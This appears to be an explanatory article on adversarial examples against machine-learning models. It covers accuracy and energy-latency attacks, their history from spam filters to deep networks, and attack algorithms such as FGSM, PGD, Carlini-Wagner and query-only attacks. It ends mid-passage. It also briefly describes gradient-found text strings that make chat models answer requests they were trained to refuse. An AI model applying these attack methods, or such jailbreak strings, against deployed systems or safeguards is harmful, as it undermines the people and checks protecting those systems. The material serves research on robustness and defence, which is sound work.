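# Adversarial Examples: Attacks on a Model's Accuracy and on Its Running Cost

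## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model fails on it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the alteration is too faint for a person to see, and the model gives a wrong answer. For example, a network that labelled the original photograph "panda" labels the altered copy "wombat". Christian Szegedy and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

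An attacker can make a model give a wrong answer. Since Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues published *Sponge Examples* in 2020, researchers have used much the same methods to make a model use more time or energy on an input, whether or not its answer changes. An accuracy attack, also called an evasion or integrity attack, aims to cause a wrong output. A cost attack, also called an energy-latency, latency or slowdown attack, aims to cause extra computation, energy use or delay.

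### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For a picture, x is a long row of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 of them. The network turns these numbers into one score per class, and a final step rescales the scores into probabilities p_k(x) that add up to 1. The answer is the class with the highest probability:

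f(x) = argmax_k p_k(x)

The highest probability is called the model's confidence. The network computes it from the input like any other output, and predictions made with 97% confidence aren't necessarily right 97% of the time.

Engineers train a classifier using a loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy L(x, y) = −log p_y(x), where y is the correct label and p_y(x) is the probability the model gives that label for input x. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training calculates how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it.

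The same calculation can also produce the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(x, y). For the picture above, this is a list of 150,528 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value increases. Ordinary training doesn't use this gradient, but an attacker uses it to change the picture in the direction that increases the loss, while leaving the weights unchanged.

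### Norms and budgets

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a wombat, which would show nothing about the model. Researchers therefore write the altered input as x + δ and limit the size of the perturbation δ. They measure that size with a norm, most often one of these two:

- the L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single value;
- the L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs.

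The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed. Many image experiments set it at 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and these values are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value in every pixel at once, each by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

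The two norms restrict different changes. Raising one colour value from 0 to its maximum gives an L2 norm of 1, but its L∞ norm is about 32 times a budget of 8/255. Shifting all 150,528 values by 8/255 stays within that L∞ budget and gives an L2 norm of about 12. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm is also given. Text has no comparable scale, because a word cannot be changed by 3%. *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (2023), which attacks the speed of language models, instead counts the words changed and allows changes to 10% of them.

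### The formal definition

Let x be an input with correct label y, which the model classifies correctly. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,
- f(x + δ) ≠ y, and
- a person would still give x + δ the label y.

A computer can check the first two conditions, but the third is harder because nobody has a formula for what a person would say. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, handle it by assuming a second, "ground-truth" classifier g that stands for human judgement. g can also return a third value, meaning the input shows nothing relevant, so a perturbation that turns the panda into static does not count as an adversarial example.

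Experimenters usually choose ε small enough that they can assume no change within the budget alters the true class, and then count every misclassification within the budget as a success (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Some papers accept x + δ as adversarial whenever the model labels it differently from x, even if the model misclassified x to begin with.

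An adversarial example is more than an ordinary mistake, and Petersen and Zech show that a classifier can have either without the other. A classifier may agree with human judgement on every natural photograph and still have adversarial examples, because a photograph is no longer natural once a computed pattern is added to it. A classifier that does make ordinary mistakes may have no adversarial examples, if the inputs it gets wrong all lie further than ε from the inputs it gets right.

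The norm is at best a stand-in for what matters in practice. Someone disguising a malicious program cares whether it still runs and does its damage, not how much the file changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attacks are a highly limited model of real threats, but argue that a system that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. That seems right, but withstanding small perturbations is only weak evidence that a system will withstand an attacker who isn't limited to them.

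### Worst-case changes and random noise

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation usually does not change the label. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared perturbations in random directions with the shortest perturbation that changes the label, measured in the L2 norm. If the input has d values and the boundary between the classes does not curve too sharply, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest one to change the label. For a picture of 150,528 values, √d is about 388.

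This is partly because random changes raise a class score about as often as they lower it, so their effects tend to cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose the sign of every change so that the effects add up (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only a random subspace with 1% of the input's dimensions. Even this attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum length, which may still be too small to see.

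Testing a model on noisy inputs is a poor substitute for attacking it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it directly may still find it.

### What the attacker wants

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, f(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular label y* chosen by the attacker, f(x + δ) = y*. The targeted requirement is stricter but often more realistic. For example, a malware writer gains only if the detector labels the malware harmless, and has no reason to make it label a harmless program malicious.

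A network can also be very confident in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large budget, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network for small colour photographs, attacked with a budget of 0.1 on differently scaled pixel values, misclassified 87.15% of them and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

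This kind of confidence defeats a common safeguard, in which a model decides the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that works this way. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping and blurring. The detector had sent those 100 to analysts, but it would not have sent them a page that it confidently judged genuine.

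### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the label, perhaps the probabilities, or, for a cost attack, the response time or energy used. Grey-box attacks fall between the two; for example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its weights. Shumailov and colleagues add a "blind" attacker, who can measure nothing on the target and has to reuse inputs that worked on another model. Inputs that also work on the target are said to transfer.

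Researchers assume that the attacker has white-box access because secrecy about a method rarely lasts, and because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, but not necessarily the reverse. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to defences and say that an evaluation should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender may keep a limited secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, just as cryptographers publish their algorithms and hide only the keys.

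### Integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally sort attacks by which of three goals they violate. Confidentiality means that information does not leak to people who should not have it. Integrity means that nobody can corrupt the system's behavior or its results. Availability means that users get timely and reliable service. Machine learning papers and reports often use "privacy" in place of "confidentiality", as NIST and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) do, but the scheme is otherwise the same.

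NIST's taxonomy classifies accuracy attacks under integrity and cost attacks under availability. The categories overlap somewhat, since NIST also lists some attacks on training data under availability, and Shumailov and colleagues allow that a badly degraded model may count as unavailable. But the distinction matters in practice for attacks on a trained model. As Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a cost attack may leave the prediction unchanged, often by design, so an operator who monitors only accuracy may not notice it.

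Cost attacks are possible because two inputs of the same size can require different amounts of computation. A plain network performs the same operations on every picture of a given size, but some chips skip multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network uses more energy. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and in an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a single typing error in a sixteen-letter word raises its token count from four to seven. A model that generates text runs once for every token it produces, until it emits an end marker, so a longer answer takes more computation. Other models are designed to vary the amount of computation by input. A multi-exit network stops at an intermediate layer once its confidence is high enough, and some vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches, drop the patches they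 score as unimportant. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) measured one such transformer at 3.12 billion arithmetic operations per ordinary picture, and at 3.98 billion for pictures of the same dimensions after an attack within ε = 8/255. Without patch-dropping, the model needs 4.54 billion.

### One problem with two objectives

Both kinds of attack fit a single formula. The attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

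maximise J(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where J is whatever the attacker wants more of. If J is the loss L(x + δ, y), this is the accuracy attack as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a targeted attack, J becomes −L(x + δ, y*), which is largest when the model gives the chosen label a high probability. If J is a cost C(x + δ), counted in operations, seconds or joules, the formula describes a cost attack. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, state the problem in this form for systems that chain several models together. *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* uses it too, with J as the number of layers that a language model runs before it stops.

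Solving this problem exactly is usually infeasible for a realistic network. An attack algorithm returns a damaging δ without proving that no worse one exists, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, whichever objective the attacker chose.

An attacker who targets cost instead of accuracy need not know the right answer, because the cost C contains no correct label. A cost attack also succeeds by degrees, up to whatever maximum the system permits, whereas an accuracy attack succeeds once the label flips. Cost is often a count of layers, patches or tokens, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Goyal and colleagues explain that the decision to do more or less work usually depends on quantities inside the network that vary smoothly, such as confidence or attention scores, so attackers target those instead. An attack can also combine the two objectives. The one that Goyal and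 colleagues tested pushes the network to keep more patches and includes a second, lightly weighted term that tries to preserve the original label.

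## Where did the idea come from, and how has its definition changed?

Attackers first fooled machine-learning systems by altering emails to get past spam filters, about ten years before anyone fooled an image classifier with invisible noise. Spammers needed changes that were easy to make and left the advertisement readable, but they didn't care whether the recipient noticed them.

### Spam filters

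Many spam filters of the early 2000s were naive Bayes classifiers, which learn how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then add up the evidence word by word. In January 2004 the programmer John Graham-Cumming gave a talk called "How to beat an adaptive spam filter" at the MIT Spam Conference. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which learned which words were most useful for getting past the first. This was a black-box attack, since he only had to see which messages arrived.

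In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list post that February, Graham-Cumming (2004) described a less effective shortcut. He collected uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web, and about 40% of them counted purely as signs of legitimate mail. He explained that a naive filter counts such a word in a message's favor wherever it appears in the message.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried a cruder attack on two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They padded one short spam message with randomly chosen common English words, making 1,000 versions for each number of added words. SpamBayes accepted 943 versions as legitimate with 100 added words and all of them with 200. Training it on the original message reduced the 943 only to 735. CRM114 caught every version, so the attack's success depended heavily on the filter.

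Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the contest a mathematical form. For a message with features x₁, x₂ and so on, a naive Bayes filter computes

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Each change to the message lowers the total by some amount and costs the spammer something. The best attack is the cheapest set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold. For example, adding a rare word that is seven times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the total by about 1.9, so a message that is 5 over the threshold needs three such words.

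This spammer gives up when the changes needed to get past the filter would lose more than they gain, for instance because the message would no longer sell anything. The attacker has no fixed perturbation budget. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (*Adversarial Learning*, 2005) called that unrealistic and studied an attacker who has to reverse-engineer the classifier. Their cost function for an attack is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, which is close to the norms that researchers later used for images.

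Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call this spam work the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers, and say it is a misconception that the field began in 2014 with deep networks. They point to a 2007 workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments, and to even earlier work that fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material. The dates support their claim, though Biggio had a stake in it because he helped write some of the neglected papers. The early work did not show that a change too small to see could be enough to fool a model.

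### Malware detectors and the gradient

Naive Bayes filters are linear, which means they add up one contribution per feature. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, which combine features in more complicated ways, would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files. It used a nonlinear support vector machine, a classifier that compares each input with selected training examples. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this to the nonlinearity. As Biggio and Roli explain, the attack could beat linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones, so its failure was little evidence that a better attack would also fail.

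That better attack appeared the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), a team that included Šrndić and Laskov. Let g(x) be the detector's score, positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, and let x⁰ be the attacker's original file. The attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the distance between two files and d_max is the budget. The algorithm repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest, and returns to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step goes too far. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this line of work with the first demonstration that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable after training. Researchers later used the same procedure, projected gradient descent, against deep networks for images.

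Biggio and colleagues push the score as low as the limit on changes allows, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch files that only just pass. Following the gradient can lead to files unlike anything in the training data, where the score is unreliable, so they add a term that favours files resembling known legitimate ones. An attacker who cannot see the detector's weights can train a substitute on similar data, preferably labelled by the detector itself, and attack the substitute. The PDF format also limits the attacker, who can add content to a file but cannot feasibly remove any.

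### The discovery in deep networks

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues were trying to see what deep networks had learned, not working on security. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it to a different class. They expected the background or the object's shape to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they set out to solve

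minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where l is the wrong label they wanted and m is the number of pixel values. The second condition keeps every value within the normal range. Because an exact solution is generally out of reach, they minimised c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, l) instead. The second term is the loss for the label l, and the constant c sets the penalty for large changes. They used L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of a function as well as its slope, and searched over c for a value that produced the label l with little distortion.

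They ran the search on three kinds of data:

- MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with linear classifiers, small fully connected networks and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input);
- ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with AlexNet, then a leading image classifier;
- about 10 million images from YouTube, with QuocNet, a network of about a billion weights that had learned without labels, to which they added a car detector.

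They found a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), on a scale from 0 to 1. For 64 photographs given to AlexNet, the average was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps in a digital colour value. Their examples included altered photographs of quite different things that AlexNet all labelled "ostrich".

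The digits needed larger changes. Average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 cut the accuracy of two fully connected networks on their training images from 100% to zero. The linear classifiers needed distortions between 0.062 and 0.14, and the one that needed the largest also misclassified 20% of ordinary test digits. By comparison, random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

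Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that examples made for one network can also fool another. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half, trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and trained a third on the other. They then made adversarial examples for each network from separate test images and gave them to the other two. The table shows the share that the other networks misclassified, first with perturbations just large enough to fool the original network and then with the same perturbations enlarged.

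| Network receiving the altered digits | Distortion about 0.06 | Distortion enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same training half, different layer sizes | 6–26% | 96–98% |
| Other training half | 5–8% | 22–50% |
| Any of the three, given random noise instead | 2–3% | about 3% |

The networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test digits, so the perturbations at their original size were only slightly more effective than noise on a network trained on different images. The enlarged perturbations are much stronger evidence that networks trained on different data share weaknesses.

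They also tried mixing adversarial examples into the training data. This brought one small network's error on ordinary test data below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% using dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting. It was an early form of adversarial training, though Biggio and Roli note that Dalvi and colleagues had proposed in 2004 to retrain a spam filter on simulated attacks.

### The 2014 definition

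Goodfellow and colleagues defined adversarial examples as inputs made by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to examples from the dataset, so that the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues looked for the most damaging change of a fixed size, which they could approximate with a single gradient calculation (the fast gradient sign method). Their definition also covered simple linear models, which they used to argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

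"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" limits the largest change to any one value because digital images usually discard differences finer than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier shouldn't react to differences that small. This argument justifies only very small limits, not the 0.25 the paper allows for handwritten digits.

A small budget also makes experiments easy to score, since the altered image can keep the original's label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, explain that the small-budget setting in the 2014 paper was intended as a toy problem, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. They write that this had not happened by 2018.

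### Objects, speech and text

In a 2017 post for OpenAI, Goodfellow and several co-authors defined adversarial examples more broadly, as any inputs that someone builds on purpose so that a model will "make a mistake". Their wording didn't mention an original input or the size of any change to it. Experiments were already starting to go beyond small changes to an original input.

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that many still fooled a classifier. Other researchers made spectacle frames that misled face recognition, stickers that made a classifier misread a stop sign, and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from many angles. The attacker cannot control the lighting or the camera in such cases, so the pattern has to still work when either changes. These patterns are often easy to see, and Gilmer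 and colleagues describe the altered stop signs as far from subtle.

In speech recognition, Carlini and co-authors created sounds that devices obeyed as commands but people could not understand. These sounds didn't have to resemble any existing recording. Later work returned to small changes and fooled speech-to-text systems with audio that was 99% similar to the original.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang attacked reading-comprehension systems in 2017 by adding a distracting sentence to a passage. The sentence was easy to see, but it met their condition that the correct answer stay the same. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients to find strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, made chat models comply. Users can type anything into a chat model, so an attacker doesn't need to keep the change small or hidden. The output also has no single correct label, so failure here means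 answering a request that the model's developer trained it to refuse.

### Does the change have to be small?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research on defences had studied a situation that no real attacker faces. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random input and may make only changes with a small norm. Gilmer and colleagues propose describing attackers by which inputs they are free to submit, and they looked for a real case of each kind.

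| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed undetectably | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that seems normal to people | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| Any input that carries certain content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
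| Any input at all | Something that unlocks a stolen phone protected by face recognition |

The researchers found many cases in which an attacker would benefit from being less noticeable, but none in which the attacker had to be. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which needs no machine learning and works in any light. The researchers also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack, and many made it easier by raising the model's error rate on unaltered inputs.

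Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is nearly invisible but usually counts as a large perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues tested a norm-based defence, the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which other researchers had failed to break within its L∞ budget of 0.3. When the attacker could change the background pixels without limit but had to leave the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. A simpler attack, which drew a random line across the digit and used no knowledge of the model, needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

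In a passage under his own name, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on part of this. He argues that the ordinary error rate matters most when nobody is attacking, but that in security it also matters whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared by many models. Inputs made with the fast gradient sign method are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, yet an attacker can find them almost at will. He therefore wants designers to estimate how often attackers will be present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model was worth its lower ordinary accuracy only if a particular attack occurred at least 7.1% of the time. He also defends research on small perturbations as basic science that may help security later.

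Carlini and colleagues argue that resisting small perturbations is a minimum test for a model. The digit classifier in the background experiment passed that test but still offered little protection.

Biggio and Roli object to a different habit, searching for the smallest perturbation that works. A real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary and will perturb the input as much as they can to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy as the allowed perturbation grows, so that the designer can see how quickly the system fails. In their test on a humanoid robot's vision system, a defence that rejected unfamiliar inputs helped only while the perturbations were small.

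Gilmer and colleagues have the stronger argument about security. A small limit on how much an input may be changed is convenient for scoring a benchmark, but an input can be adversarial even if the change exceeds that limit.

### Cost as an objective

All of these definitions assume that the attacker wants a wrong output. Research on cost attacks against neural networks took shape in 2020, in four papers that targeted different ways of saving computation or energy. *ILFO*, by Mirazul Haque and colleagues, altered images so that networks that normally skip some layers or blocks would run more of them. *Sponge Examples* raised energy use and delay in both language and image models. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, by Sarada Krithivasan and colleagues, reduced the number of zeros inside a network, so that hardware that skips zeros would have more to process. Sanghyun Hong and colleagues introduced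 DeepSloth, which stops multi-exit networks from finishing early.

The new objective also changed how researchers classify attacks. In 2017 Biggio and Roli sorted attacks in a table by the attacker's goal (integrity, availability or privacy) and the data the attacker controls (test or training data). They listed adversarial examples under integrity and test data, and put only a dash under availability and test data. NIST's current taxonomy, published in 2025, keeps evasion attacks under integrity but lists energy-latency attacks under availability, and an attacker can carry these out by querying a deployed model.

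## How are perturbations that cause misclassification found?

Most accuracy attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to decide how to change each input value. An attacker who cannot compute this gradient can estimate it from the model's outputs, search for a perturbation without it, or compute it on a different model and hope that the resulting perturbation also fools the target model.

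### One step along the gradient

Close to the original input x, the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the perturbation. If g stands for the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y), the first-order expansion is

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while keeping every |δᵢ| at or below ε. Each term contains only one δᵢ, so the attacker can choose them separately: +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

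δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

A linear model shows how much the signs matter. Take a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and a score equal to Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where every weight wᵢ is either 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255, changing a single value moves the score by only about 0.0003. If the attacker matches every change to the sign of its weight, the changes add up to

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

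If the attacker picks the signs at random, the changes mostly cancel out. Their total averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score about 55 times (√3,072) as far as a typical random perturbation of the same size. Suppose the model converts a score s into a probability of "cat" with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the original picture scores 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%. The aligned perturbation lowers the score by 0.96, which reduces the probability to 39% and changes the label. The random perturbation changes the probability by about 0.4 percentage points.

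For a linear model with two classes, FGSM gives the worst possible perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. Deeper networks did little better, with an error rate of 89.4% on digits.

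The best-known illustration of FGSM is a photograph of a panda. FGSM changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, gave the photograph. The perturbation used ε = 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is one of the 255 steps in a digital colour value.

In a deep network, the straight-line approximation gets worse further from x, so one large step can fail to cause a misclassification. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tried to make Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, give randomly chosen wrong labels. FGSM succeeded on 2% of the pictures, even though they tried many values of ε for each one. A version of FGSM that took many small steps succeeded on 99%.

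### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates the gradient after every small step. With an L∞ budget, Mądry and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point x⁰ within ε of the original input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xᵗ.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it to the nearest allowed value.
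5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

where Π is the projection, which for the L∞ norm is Π(z)ᵢ = min(max(zᵢ, xᵢ − ε), xᵢ + ε). For example, if the budget lets a red value rise no higher than 128 and the next step would take it from 127 to 129, the projection sets it to 128. Implementations also keep every value within the normal range for an image. The method is a "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

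The extra steps matter most against networks that resist simple attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on attacked versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered test pictures. With ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

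PGD could still stop at a perturbation that no small step improves, even if a much better one exists elsewhere. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better, though they accept that an isolated perturbation with much higher loss could exist. Their evidence, from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, is a good reason to use PGD as a standard test, but it doesn't guarantee that PGD finds the strongest perturbation.

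### The smallest perturbation, and gradients that vanish

PGD sets a limit on the size of the perturbation and raises the loss within it. Carlini and Wagner chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output it, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. They wanted to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

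A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written Z_k(x), and then converts the logits into probabilities. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant, such as 100, during training but not when the network is in use, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual. In use, its probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds them off, and the gradient of the loss becomes exactly zero. Existing attacks failed because they needed that gradient to determine how to change the input, even though there were still adversarial examples close to the original inputs.

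Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working with the logits directly. For a target label t, their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

The difference inside f is how far the highest-scoring other class leads the target class. It stays positive until the target overtakes, and its gradient remains useful even when the gradients of the probabilities are not. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target has to get, with zero giving the smallest perturbations and larger values giving more confident errors. A binary search finds the smallest c that produces the target label. Writing the altered picture as ½(tanh(w) + 1) keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 while the search runs over w, which can take any value.

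The attack succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested. With randomly chosen target labels, distillation raised the average L2 size of the perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 for handwritten digits, and from 0.33 to 0.60 for CIFAR-10. These were modest gains for a defence that had seemed almost unbeatable. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones, but never took more than a few minutes per image.

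When the gradients are usable, the choice of objective matters less. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the Carlini-Wagner objective on their CIFAR-10 network, the network's accuracy was 46.8%, almost the same as with the ordinary loss.

### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker who can see a model's probabilities can estimate the gradient by trying small changes. Changing one value at a time is slow. Inception-v3 takes pictures with 268,203 values, so estimating one gradient this way needs at least that many queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once instead. They drew n patterns of random noise, u₁ to uₙ, added and subtracted each one, and computed

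ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σⱼ uⱼ [p(x + σuⱼ) − p(x − σuⱼ)]

Here p is the probability of the label the attacker wants, and σ is the size of the noise. Patterns count positively toward ĝ if they raise this probability and negatively if they lower it. The attacker then runs PGD using the sign of ĝ.

They also designed attacks for models that reveal less. If the attacker sees only the top label and its probability, the attack starts from a picture that already has the target label and moves it towards the original in stages, keeping the target label on top. If the attacker sees only the label, the attack replaces the probability with the share of noisy copies of the picture that still receive the target label. The table shows the results for Inception-v3, with random target labels and ε = 0.05.

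| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

At the time, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries beyond a free allowance. At that rate, the median attack would cost about $28 with probabilities and about $6,500 with labels alone. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes an attack much more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

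Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) had already shown in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker can find such perturbations using only the model's output labels. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers. Each move combines a random sideways step with a small step towards the original image, and the attacker keeps it only if the answer stays wrong. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the answer wrong, the attacker makes those steps smaller.

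On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million predictions per picture. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed only 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations, but its median perturbation was about 1.5 times as large in the L2 norm. The Boundary Attack also worked on distilled networks, since it uses no gradient that a defence could hide. Two commercial Clarifai models, which recognised brands and celebrities, were harder to fool and usually needed larger changes, some slightly noticeable.

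Many later attacks try to use fewer queries. To compare two directions, an attacker would normally measure the distance to the boundary in each, which takes several queries. *ADBA* (2024) instead tests both directions at the same distance. If only one causes an error, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to find the exact boundary in either.

### Attacks that transfer

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a substitute model and attacking that. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that MetaMind had trained automatically from data they uploaded. They could see only the labels it assigned. They drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad, labeled them using the classifier, and trained a substitute on the results. They then changed each image slightly in the direction that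 most affected the substitute's output, labeled the new images the same way, and added them to the set. The set doubled in each of six rounds, to 6,400 images.

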